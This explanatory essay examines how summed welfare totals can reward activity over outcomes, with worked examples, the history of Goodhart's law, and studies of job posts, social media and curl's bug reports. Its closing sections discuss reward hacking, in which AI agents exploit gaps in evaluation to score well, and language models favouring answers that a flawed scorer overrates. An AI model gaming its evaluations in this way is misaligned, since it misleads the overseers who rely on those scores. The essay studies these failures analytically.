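# When total welfare measures reward activity: Goodhart's law and summed payoffs

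## What a summed welfare measure is

A summed welfare measure is the sum of the gains and losses of everyone in a system, such as a market, a country, a website or a group of computer programs. Economists use these totals to compare policies, and people who evaluate other systems have adopted them. A known weakness is that the total can rise because people interact more, even if the interactions do no one more good. This becomes more likely when someone has a reason to raise the total.

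One trade is enough to show how the adding works. A buyer values a good at 10, meaning that she would pay up to 10 for it. Supplying it costs the seller 6, and the two agree on a price of 8. The buyer gains 10 − 8 = 2 and the seller gains 8 − 6 = 2, which makes 4 between them. Had they settled on 9, the buyer would have gained 1 and the seller 3, and the sum would still have been 4. For any value v, cost c and price p,

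(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

The price cancels out of the sum, leaving v − c, which economists call the surplus of the trade. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both at least as well off as before. Outside that range, one of them refuses and no trade takes place.

Total surplus is the same quantity added over many trades. Suppose that four buyers value one unit each at 10, 9, 8 and 7, and that four sellers have costs of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Pair the keenest buyer with the cheapest seller, and work down:

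| Trades made | Surplus of the latest trade | Total surplus | Average per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 |

At a market price of 8, the first two pairs gain from trading, the third neither gains nor loses, and the fourth doesn't trade. Forcing the fourth pair to trade would reduce the total surplus from 6 to 4. If the evaluator has the right values and costs, then, total surplus does not rise merely because a trade takes place, and it falls with every trade whose cost exceeds its value.

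Nothing in the arithmetic requires a market. If u₁ is the payoff of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on through all n of them, the general form is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

and an evaluator who goes through the interactions one at a time, adding up what each was worth to everybody, arrives at the same W.

### Why economists add payoffs up

The classic defence is an essay that Arnold Harberger published in 1971, "Three Basic Postulates for Applied Welfare Economics". He offered it as an open letter to his profession, pleading for a common convention, and expressly not as a piece of research. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*, restate the postulates as working rules:

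1. The price that a buyer in a competitive market would pay for one more unit measures what that unit is worth to the buyer.
2. The price at which a competitive supplier would just be willing to provide one more unit measures the resources that the unit uses up.
3. Costs and benefits go into the sum without regard to who bears or enjoys them. A dollar counts as a dollar.

The first two rules supply v and c, and the third permits the plus sign.

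Their example is a cement plant on the edge of a town. The owners' accounts show whether the plant makes money for the owners. The economic analysis starts from those accounts and brings in everyone else. If the plant pays its workers more than the going wage, the excess is a gain to the workers. Its income tax is a cost to the owners and a gain to the government. If its smoke harms a neighbourhood, the damage to health and comfort goes in as a cost. When the grand total is positive, the plant adds to the welfare of the country and the country should have it, even though some people lose. The justification is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The rule asks only that compensation be possible; nobody has to pay it. (How to add up the payoffs of rich and poor is a question of its own, and Jenkins and colleagues allow extra credit for meeting the basic needs of the poor.)

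A careful sum of this kind differs considerably from a count of output. Suppose the new plant sells 100 tonnes, and this extra supply pushes the price down from 10 to 9 a tonne. At the lower price, customers buy 60 tonnes more, while older producers cut back by 40. Only 60 of the plant's 100 tonnes are new consumption, and buyers value them at between 9 and 10 a tonne, say 9.5. The other 40 replace cement the town already had, which saves the older producers labour and fuel, again worth about 9.5 a tonne. The gross benefit is 570 + 380 = 950, against sales receipts of 900. The analyst must still subtract the cost of building and running the plant from the 950.

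The method is attractive because it needs little more than prices and quantities. The analyst does not have to know what anyone feels or decide who deserves what. But the method relies heavily on the first postulate, which equates what people would pay with what does them good. The economist Arthur Pigou had already argued in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that a desire need not be proportional to the satisfaction that comes from fulfilling it. People make mistakes about what will please them, and they may desire a pleasure more strongly than its worth warrants. Pigou complained that some economists used "utility" for both desire and satisfaction, and he used the word only for satisfaction. If he is right, even a faultless total of surplus measures welfare only indirectly.

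Several other measures resemble total surplus. The closest is the cost-benefit total of a project such as a dam or a cement plant. Gross domestic product, or GDP, adds up the market value of what a country produces for final use. A good that sells for 8 adds 8 to GDP, whereas its price cancels out of total surplus. GDP's defects as a guide to welfare are well known and need separate treatment. The newest of these measures comes from tests of AI agents, programs that act on their own toward a goal. A researcher can have groups of agents bargain or play a game over many rounds, add up the scores within each group, and rank the groups by their totals.

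### Target, proxy and the two totals

In all these cases, an evaluator uses a measurable quantity, the *proxy*, to stand in for the good they actually want, the *target*. The target might be people's welfare, for example, and it may or may not be measurable. An *interaction* is one unit of whatever the evaluator counts, such as a trade, a message, a visit, a task, or a round of a game.

*Activity* is what people did and how often, and an *outcome* is the change it made for someone. For example, a clinic's forty daily consultations are activity, while a patient being able to climb the stairs again is an outcome. Activity is usually much easier to record, which is one reason proxies tend to measure it.

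An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the interaction. Suppose the trade at the start, with its surplus of 4, also sends dust over a neighbour's garden and does 5 worth of damage. An evaluator who looks only at the buyer and seller records 4, but the trade leaves the three people worse off by 1 in total. The *recorded total* is the sum of the payoffs that the measure assigns to all interactions, which here is 4. The *true total* is the sum of what the interactions are really worth, including every cost to everyone, which here is −1.

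### Number times average

Any total over interactions obeys a simple identity:

total = number of interactions × average payoff

It holds by definition, since the average is the total divided by the number. In the table of four trades it reads 1 × 4, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and 4 × 1. The identity is useful because it splits any change in a total into two parts, exactly and with nothing left over:

change in total = (change in number × old average) + (new number × change in average)

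The first part is the *volume effect*, which comes from the change in the number of interactions. Suppose the members of an online forum exchange 100 messages in one week with an average recorded payoff of 4, and 150 the next week with an average of 3. The total rises from 400 to 450 even though the average payoff falls. The volume effect adds 50 × 4 = 200 and the lower average subtracts 150 × 1 = 150, leaving a net rise of 50.

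If the recorded payoffs are the real ones, the members are better off by 50 in the second week, and objecting to the average would be a mistake. It would be like stopping the market in the table after one trade because the second is worth less than the first. The identity shows where a rise in the total came from, but not whether the rise is worth having. That depends on whether the extra interactions were really worth what the evaluator recorded for them. The identity also shows that someone who wants a higher total can raise either the average payoff or the number of interactions, and raising the number is often easier.

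### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Several "laws" describe what happens when people want a higher number. Writers often conflate them, but they originally concerned quite different things.

Charles Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to use the money supply as a guide to policy. Each chose the definition of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) describes the British case. A Bank study of 1970 found that incomes and interest rates had a stable relationship both with narrow money and with a broad measure, £M3, which also included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 and used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending. In 1972 and 1973, broad money then grew far faster than incomes and interest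 rates could explain. The equation for £M3 had failed within a couple of years of being estimated, while the one for narrow money held. Other countries had similar trouble, and the indicator the central bank had chosen almost always broke down worst.

Goodhart made this point as a joke at a conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists under July 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He also links it to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a new policy changes how people behave and so upsets relationships estimated under the old one. Goodhart adds that authorities like to show that they have met the targets they set, and may ignore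 manipulation by the people they regulate.

The case that gave rise to Goodhart's law is messier than the law's fame suggests. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart puts much of the blame on the lifting of controls, which set the banks competing for deposits. The surge in £M3 also came before the surge in inflation, which persuaded most British monetarists (economists who held that money drives prices) that £M3 was the measure to watch after all. £M3 was still informative even though it had lost its steady relationship with income.

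Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator invites corruption and distorts the process it was meant to monitor. For example, school tests may indicate general achievement well enough under ordinary teaching, but once teachers aim at the scores, the tests lose their value as indicators and the education suffers too. Goodhart's remark doesn't cover this harm to the education itself. For welfare totals, the equivalent harm is more worrying than the loss of a good indicator, because it reduces the welfare that the total is meant to measure. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing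 Variants of Goodhart's Law* that his law arguably has precedence.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. She was drawing on Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Writers still credit Strathern's sentence to Goodhart, although *Goodhart's law* credits it to her.

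The misattribution matters because the two sentences make different claims. Goodhart said that a statistical relationship tends to fail under pressure. Strathern's version omits "tends" and condemns every target. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* objects that this cannot be right, and certainly cannot be Goodhart's view, since he advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. The weaker, defensible claim is that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use the measure for control or reward. How fast and how far this happens depends on which of several kinds of failure is involved.

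### Neither fraud nor noise

Fraud looks similar but has a different remedy. Somebody records a trade that never took place or a payoff that nobody received, and an auditor can find the fraud by checking the entries against the facts.

The other source of error is noise, which shrinks relative to the total as the number of trades grows. Suppose an evaluator records each surplus of 4 with an independent random error of about 1, as often too high as too low. Over 100 trades the total should be 400, and it will typically be off by about 10, or 2.5 per cent. Over 10,000 trades it should be 40,000, and it will typically be off by about 100, or 0.25 per cent. Now suppose the evaluator records every payoff to buyer and seller perfectly but omits a cost of 1 that each trade imposes on a bystander. The recorded total is 400 instead of 300 over 100 trades, and 40,000 instead of 30,000 over 10,000 trades.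 It is a third too high at any scale, and a larger sample makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

In Goodhart's banking example, the money figures could rise without anyone falsifying an entry. Banks competing for market share raised the interest on large deposits so far, relative to what they charged for loans, that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back in a bank, a practice known as "round-tripping". If a firm borrowed £1 million at 12 per cent and deposited it at 12.5, it would earn £5,000 a year, and £M3 would rise by £1 million. Both the loan and the deposit would be real and correctly recorded. *Whither Now?* leaves open how much such deals added to the money figures.

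## How a total can rise while welfare falls

The trade that sent dust over a neighbour's garden added 4 to the recorded total and subtracted 1 from the true total. Each additional trade like this widens the gap between them, even if nobody is trying to raise the recorded total.

### Two thresholds

Suppose that an interaction succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the two parties gain 2 between them. If it fails, they lose 1, and people outside the interaction lose another 2. (The numbers are those that Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) use for the baseline of a simulated economy of AI agents in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*.) An evaluator who records only what happens to the two parties will enter, on average,

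2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

per interaction, which is positive whenever p is above 1/3. The true value also includes the outsiders' expected loss of 2(1 − p):

(3p − 1) − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 0.6. Every interaction with a chance of success between 1/3 and 0.6 therefore raises the recorded total but lowers the true one. At p = 0.45, for example, the evaluator records a gain of 0.35, while the true total falls by 0.75.

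In 100 interactions at p = 0.9, about 90 succeed and 10 fail, so the evaluator records 180 − 10 = 170. Outsiders lose 20 from the ten failures, so the true total is 150. If 200 interactions at p = 0.45 are added, about 90 of them succeed and 110 fail. The parties still gain 180 − 110 = 70 from these, but outsiders lose 220.

| Interactions | Number | Recorded total | True total | Recorded average |
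|---|---|---|---|---|
| At p = 0.9 | 100 | 170 | 150 | 1.7 |
| At p = 0.45 | 200 | 70 | −150 | 0.35 |
| Together | 300 | 240 | 0 | 0.8 |

The recorded total has risen by 41 per cent, but the extra interactions have cancelled out all the good that the original hundred did. Someone who looks only at the total sees an improvement. The drop in the recorded average from 1.7 to 0.8 ought to be a warning, and the evaluator will see it by splitting the change in the total into a gain of 340 from higher volume and a loss of 270 from the lower average.

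The parties to the extra interactions each expect a gain, so they go ahead of their own accord.

The thresholds have a general form. If a success gives the parties g, a failure costs them l, and a failure costs outsiders h, then the recorded payoff is positive above

p = l / (g + l)

and the true value is positive above

p = (l + h) / (g + l + h)

The two thresholds are equal when h = 0. As h grows, the true threshold rises towards 1 while the recorded one stays the same. If each failure had harmed outsiders by 7 instead of 2, an interaction would have needed an 80 per cent chance of success to be worth having, but the parties would still have gone ahead at 34 per cent.

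The same result holds without probabilities. If the evaluator records a gain of r for an interaction that actually does harm of t, adding n such interactions raises the recorded total by nr and lowers the true total by nt. With enough of them, the recorded total exceeds any given figure. In the example, raising the recorded total from 170 to 1,000 takes 2,372 interactions at p = 0.45, and by then the true total is about −1,630. The recorded total can rise without limit only if the supply of such interactions never runs out and their payoffs stay the same as the number grows. In practice, people run short of partners or hours, and the recorded total levels off, possibly long after the true total has turned negative.

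### Job posts and social media

An experiment on an online labour market came close to this pattern. In June and July 2023, the site offered randomly selected first-time employers a draft job advertisement, which the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from a sentence or two of description. About three quarters of them accepted. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report that the offer made employers 19 per cent more likely to post a job and cut their writing time by 44 per cent, but produced no more matches between employers and workers. A lower hiring rate offset the extra posts. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that posts written with AI were 15 per cent less likely to lead to a hire. For every 100 posts without the tool there were 119 with it, and those 119 led to about as many hires as 101 posts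 without it (119 × 0.85 ≈ 101).

Some of the extra posts came from employers who had little intention of hiring and wanted to see who was available. The drafts were also vaguer. An employer who once would have asked for four years of Python might now advertise for an experienced go-getter. Applicants had read a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious, because such a post took time to write before the tool was available.

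The tool left applicants worse off. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton 2024), an earlier draft of the study, reports that in a sample of 181,962 employers, those with the tool received 106,565 additional applications but made no additional hires. The later version estimates that jobseekers' loss from each post is six times the employer's saving in time. If the employer saves 1, the applicants lose 6, for a net loss of 5. A platform that counted posts, or asked only employers how they liked the tool, would have recorded a success.

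The experiment covered only new employers on one site, and its language model is now several generations old. A better model might ask the employer for the missing details. The earlier draft also does not establish whether the tool brought employers back to post later jobs, which could have justified some of the waste. But the employers' gain and the applicants' loss come from the same experiment, so their opposite signs do not depend on comparing two unlike groups of users.

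Researchers have found that the same people can place a positive or negative value on social media, depending on whether others keep using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. They first asked how much students would want to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Active users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, sums that economists would ordinarily count as the users' surplus. The researchers then asked about having all participating students at the university deactivate together. Users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram.

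The answers are consistent, because a student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is doing and a student who leaves with the others doesn't. Bursztyn and colleagues write this as an identity:

individual surplus = value of the platform existing − value of being a non-user among users

For TikTok, the averages give 55 = −24 − (−79). On these figures, being on TikTok is $24 worse than a world without it, and being the only one off it is $79 worse. A student is better off staying if the others do, but all of them would be better off if nobody were there. A company can therefore raise the recorded total of individual surpluses by making life more unpleasant for people who don't use its product.

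There are reasons to be cautious about the exact amounts. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, chose to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and respondents to the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. But doubt about the plan does not seem to explain the result, since those who thought it more likely to go ahead placed an even lower value on the platform. When the researchers asked users of maps and navigation apps the same questions, by contrast, the collective valuation was lower than the individual one but still clearly positive, so more use of these apps appears to be a real gain.

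Even within a single platform, activity can raise or lower welfare. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which users choose between posting their true views and posting what will earn likes. Compared with a world in which users do not interact, the sum of their utilities is positive under some conditions and negative under others. When opinion is highly polarised and the topic is moderately intense, users chase likes, and their total utility is lower than if they had posted honestly, because some of them see more posts that clash with their own views. The model is theoretical and proves nothing about any actual platform.

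### Four conditions

More is really better, and a rising total can be taken at face value, when four conditions hold.

1. The evaluator counts each value once. Suppose a mill sells flour to a baker for 4, and the baker sells the bread for 10. Adding the two sales gives 14, although the price of the bread already includes the 4 for the flour.
2. The evaluator leaves out nobody whom the interaction affects. A bar that stays open until three gives its customers a good night and its owner a profit. The neighbours' lost sleep belongs in the same sum.
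3. The recorded payoff is a real benefit, net of the time and resources that went into it. A help desk that solves a problem in three messages serves the customer better than one that needs twelve. An evaluator who credits every message as a benefit will give the slower desk four times the score.
4. The payoffs can properly be added across people. Suppose a deal earns a millionaire $10 and costs a poor neighbour $8. The sum of +2 is a gain in welfare only if a dollar matters about as much to one as to the other.

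If the evaluator has counted every value once, included everyone and subtracted the costs, each entry equals what the interaction was worth to the people it affected. If those amounts can also be added, the recorded total equals the true total, and the two thresholds are the same. The recorded total is wrong in the worked example only because the evaluator left out the outsiders.

An interaction's effect on everyone includes its effect on people in other interactions. A new job advertisement may fill a post with a worker whom another employer would have hired. The advertisement is then worth what the new match adds minus what the other employer loses. An evaluator who values each interaction as if the others stayed unchanged will overstate the gain from adding more interactions to a crowded market.

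A record can be useful without meeting all four conditions. If an evaluator records half the true value of every interaction, the total is wrong, but it still rises and falls with the true total. Uneven errors are more dangerous, even when every entry has the right sign. Suppose the evaluator records 1 for a task worth 3, and 3 for a task worth 1. A manager who replaces the more valuable task with the less valuable one raises the record by 2 and lowers the true total by 2, without changing the number of tasks. The volume effect is therefore one of several ways a flawed total can go wrong, though it is probably the easiest to bring about.

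### When there is too little activity

An evaluator who distrusts high volume can do just as much damage by preventing useful interactions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible interactions with the payoffs from the worked example, and their chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The evaluator sets a cut-off and admits every interaction whose chance of success is above it.

| Cut-off | Interactions admitted | Recorded total | True total | Recorded average |
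|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 185 | 175 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 560 | 400 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 667 | 667 | 222 | 1.0 |
| None | 1,000 | 500 | −500 | 0.5 |

The highest true total attainable, which economists call the *first best*, is 400. An evaluator who allows only interactions with at least a 0.9 chance of success gets less than half of that. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 adds 300 interactions and raises both the recorded and the true total. Lowering it further to 1/3, the cut-off the parties would choose themselves, raises the recorded total by 107 but lowers the true total by 178. The recorded average falls at both steps, even though the first is beneficial, so a falling average is only a reason to examine the new interactions.

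Leaving people out of the sum can also make a useful interaction look worthless. If outsiders instead lose nothing from a failure and gain 2 from a success, as neighbours might from a vaccination, the evaluator still records 3p − 1, but the true value is 5p − 1, which is positive above p = 0.2. At p = 0.3 the parties expect to lose 0.1 and will refuse, although the expected total gain for everyone is 0.5, so paying people to interact more is the right policy here.

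The same remedy applies to markets with too little trade, such as the market of four buyers and four sellers if it had stopped after one trade. Evidence from labour platforms is mixed on whether cheaper entry is beneficial. Wiles and Horton cite a 1986 theoretical paper by Mankiw and Whinston, who argued that free entry to a market is not always best for society. They also cite a 2023 study by Filippas and colleagues of an online labour market that subsidised entry, where the financial benefits to workers outweighed the cost of the additional job search. Cheaper entry was wasteful in one market but worthwhile in the other, so the number of entrants alone could not have shown whether it was beneficial.

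In some games, the rules guarantee that more activity raises total welfare. Players in a public-goods game put money into a common pot, the organiser multiplies it, and everyone shares the result equally. If the organiser doubles the pot, each dollar contributed returns two dollars to the group, so total payoff rises by one dollar. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a test of whether language models keep public promises, therefore uses total contributions to measure collective welfare in this game. It uses different measures for other games. When diners split a restaurant bill, a lower total counts as better. When players draw on a shared resource, the measure is whether their combined use stays within a fixed limit. The experimenters could choose a suitable measure for each game because they knew its rules.

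Outside a game, extra activity may switch between helping and harming without notice. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have seen this happen twice in two years. From 2019 the project paid rewards to people who reported real security flaws. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which 15.4 per cent were genuine vulnerabilities and a further 19.4 per cent were ordinary bugs, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), a blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. A wave of groundless reports followed, many of them written with AI. By early July 2025 only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities.

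Each report takes up the team's time whether or not it is right. Stenberg writes in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four of the team's seven members look at every report and spend half an hour to three hours each, so one report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. At the older success rate, the team had to read six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, which took between 10 and 78 hours. At 5 per cent, it had to read twenty, which took between 30 and 240 hours. The project closed the reward scheme at the start of February 2026.

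*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the number of reports from March at about double the 2025 rate, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16 per cent. With twice as many reports, each about three times as likely to be right, the team was finding roughly six times as many real flaws. The AI tools had improved and the rewards had ended, and Stenberg's figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The number of reports had also risen in 2025, so the count alone did not show that the later reports were more accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg rejects the advice to disregard whatever AI has helped to find, since that would leave real vulnerabilities in software that people use every day.

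The useful reports still take time. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) relays Stenberg's account that by late May 2026 they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that he was spending nearly all his working days on them. All the vulnerabilities found in curl in the past few years have been of low or medium severity, so the benefit of fixing one more is modest. The hours come from a small team, some of whom may have only three a week to give.

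## Why the gap widens when people aim at the total

In most of the cases so far, people pursued their own goals and the total rose as a by-product. Once a manager rewards the total, people have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it. A small model shows how that search can help at first and do harm later.

### Ten hours of hurried work

A caseworker has ten hours and divides them into sessions of t hours each, so she holds 10/t sessions. Her employer records a payoff of 4√t for each one. The square root gives diminishing returns: a four-hour session achieves twice as much as a one-hour session, not four times as much. Each client also has to travel to the office and explain the case from the beginning. This costs the client 2 however short the session is, and the employer leaves it out. A session is therefore worth 4√t − 2, and the totals are

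recorded total = (10/t) × 4√t = 40/√t

true total = 40/√t − 20/t

| Length of session | Sessions | Recorded payoff of each | True value of each | Recorded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.5 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 40 | 2 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 min 40 s | 90 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 120 | −60 |

Cutting the sessions from four hours to one doubles the recorded total and raises the true total by a third. Every further cut raises the recorded total but lowers the true total. If R is the recorded total, the true total is R − R²/80, so the gap between them is R²/80, which quadruples each time R doubles.

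A smaller omission only delays the turning point. If the burden of each session on the client were 0.2 instead of 2, the best length would be 36 seconds, and the caseworker could still raise the record by going shorter. In practice the formula would stop holding long before sessions got that short, so an omission that small might never matter. If the employer subtracted the full 2 from every entry, a caseworker who aimed at the record would choose one-hour sessions.

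### Four types of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under pressure. They often occur together.

*Regressional* failure requires only random error. Such errors matter little in a single large total, but they mislead an evaluator who picks the highest of many. Suppose 1,000 town markets have 100 trades each. Their true totals vary around 400 by about 10, and the recorded totals contain errors of about 10. If the evaluator gives a prize to a market that recorded 440, its true total is probably nearer 420, because about half of its lead over the average is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say regressional failure is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest type to beat. The evaluator can use Bayes' rule to discount the 440 to 420.

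The discount works because the errors in this example are mild. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They call the law *weak* when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. Errors with a long tail, meaning that huge ones are not very rare, make the strong form more likely. The top of the ranking then consists mostly of errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines the same distinction without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

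In *extremal* failure, pressure pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A clinic might credit every dose of a painkiller with a benefit of 3. That may be right for the first few doses in a day, but a patient who takes twenty will damage her liver. The same failure occurs with the hurried caseworker. In four-hour sessions, the omitted cost is a quarter of the recorded payoff, and an employer who had seen only those sessions might reasonably ignore it. When sessions shrink to under seven minutes, it is one and a half times the recorded payoff.

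A high correlation under ordinary conditions offers little protection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model chooses among three answers. It ordinarily gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third has a superficial feature that the proxy rewards. Across the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88. But a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give the worst one every time, and average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

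*Causal* failure comes from the evaluator's own intervention. Suppose good librarians increase both loans and reader satisfaction, so a city notices that library branches with many loans have contented readers. It credits each loan with a benefit of 3, then tries to raise the total by cutting the loan period from four weeks to two. Readers who need four weeks now renew once, which doubles their recorded loans even though they read no more than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the equivalent for language models. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long. A scoring program that learns to favour length will then encourage longer answers that are no better.

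In *adversarial* failure, someone else exploits the measure for their own ends. The usual illustration, possibly a legend, is the British reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. If the authorities credit each dead snake with a benefit of 5, then 1,000 farmed snakes add 5,000 to the recorded total without making the streets safer. The person exploiting the measure doesn't need a reward from the evaluator. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites electricity grids that set prices by a known formula. The owner of a power plant can time its maintenance to move the price, as Enron did legally.

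Manheim adds a failure he calls accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system into conditions none of them would have reached alone. Summed measures seem especially prone to it. If fifty boat operators each add one trip a day to a reef, each adds a small and apparently harmless amount to the recorded total, but the reef is exposed to fifty more trips a day.

### When paid and unpaid work compete

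Economists had a theory of this problem well before they applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. The worker divides her effort among the tasks. Her pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance, and the two parties' joint surplus is

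benefit to the employer − cost of effort − cost of risk

The fixed wage cancels out, as the price of a trade does. The cost of risk arises because noisy measurements make bonus pay unpredictable. With one measure, this cost is ½ra²s, where r is the worker's dislike of risk, a is the bonus rate and s is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the bonus rate quadruples the cost.

In earlier theory, the employer weighed the extra effort a bonus brings against the risk it puts on the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that a bonus directs attention. They focus on the case where the burden on the worker depends only on her total effort, so that attention given to one task is taken from the others.

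Suppose a worker is content to put in eight hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between serving customers, which her employer can measure, and looking after the machines, which he can't. The employer's benefit is 10√(ab), where a and b are the hours spent on each task. At four hours each, it is 40. If he now pays even a small bonus for service, she earns most by spending all eight hours on it, and his benefit falls to zero, so he does best to pay no bonus.

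This example is deliberately extreme. A worker who took some pride in the machines would not neglect them for a small bonus. If well-kept machines also made service faster, rewarding service might improve maintenance. The more general result is that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the less an employer should pay for measured performance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the argument over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity and good writing in favour of tested skills. If the opponents are right, a fixed salary can be the best contract, even if teachers respond strongly to money. The theory may also explain why a freelance writer is often paid by the word while a staff reporter on the same publication gets a salary. Some evidence comes from the electronics industry, where firms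 tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, when some of the work was hard to measure.

Besides weakening incentive pay, the employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. He can also restrict competing activities, such as private business in working hours. In the ten-hour model, a caseworker on a fixed wage might never discover that one-hour sessions are better than four-hour ones. The employer would miss a gain of 5 in the true total, but he would avoid the loss of 75 that follows if she shortens sessions from four hours to under seven minutes.

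### Does the same hold for AI agents?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the multitask model over to AI. *Reward hacking* is their subject: an AI agent gets a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation instead of doing what its designers wanted. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, for example accuracy and clarity. Call their number N.
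2. The evaluator compresses them into a smaller number of measurements, K.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. Tools interact, so the number of relevant qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

For their main result, Wang and Huang add to their axioms the assumption that the agent acts as if it maximised a mixture of the evaluator's reward and the designer's true objective, with a share λ on the reward. A quality that the evaluator ignores therefore keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, while one that earns some reward keeps more. Given diminishing returns to effort, they prove that the agent puts too little effort into the ignored qualities and that the true total falls short of the first best.

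The proof shows that there is a loss, which may be small or large. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is five units each, for a total of 4.47. If the evaluator rewards only the first quality, at its proper weight, then with λ = 0.5 the agent spends eight units on the first and two on the second. The total falls to 4.24, a loss of 5 per cent. With λ = 0.9 the agent spends 9.9 and 0.1, and the loss is about 23 per cent.

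The axioms alone do not imply a loss either, so a summed welfare measure need not fail just because it is one number. An evaluator could report only the correctly weighted sum of all N qualities. This satisfies the second axiom, since one is less than N, yet an agent that maximises the sum reaches the first best. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction, but if the score is the true total, that is the right direction. Their proof depends on some qualities getting no reward at all, which is a stronger assumption than having few measurements.

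"Equilibrium" also overstates the result. In economics, it usually means that everyone involved is doing the best they can, given what the others do. Here only the agent chooses, and the evaluator never responds. The first proof doesn't rule out a developer noticing the neglected quality and adding it to the evaluation.

The second proof is meant to show that developers can't expand evaluation as fast as new tools add qualities to check. If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 10 + 45 = 55 qualities to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. An evaluator who can make five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. The falling share follows from the axioms whenever the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang then use the first result to conclude that the distortion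 must grow as well. But that result doesn't show that a lower share of coverage means a larger loss, since most of the unchecked pairs might hardly matter.

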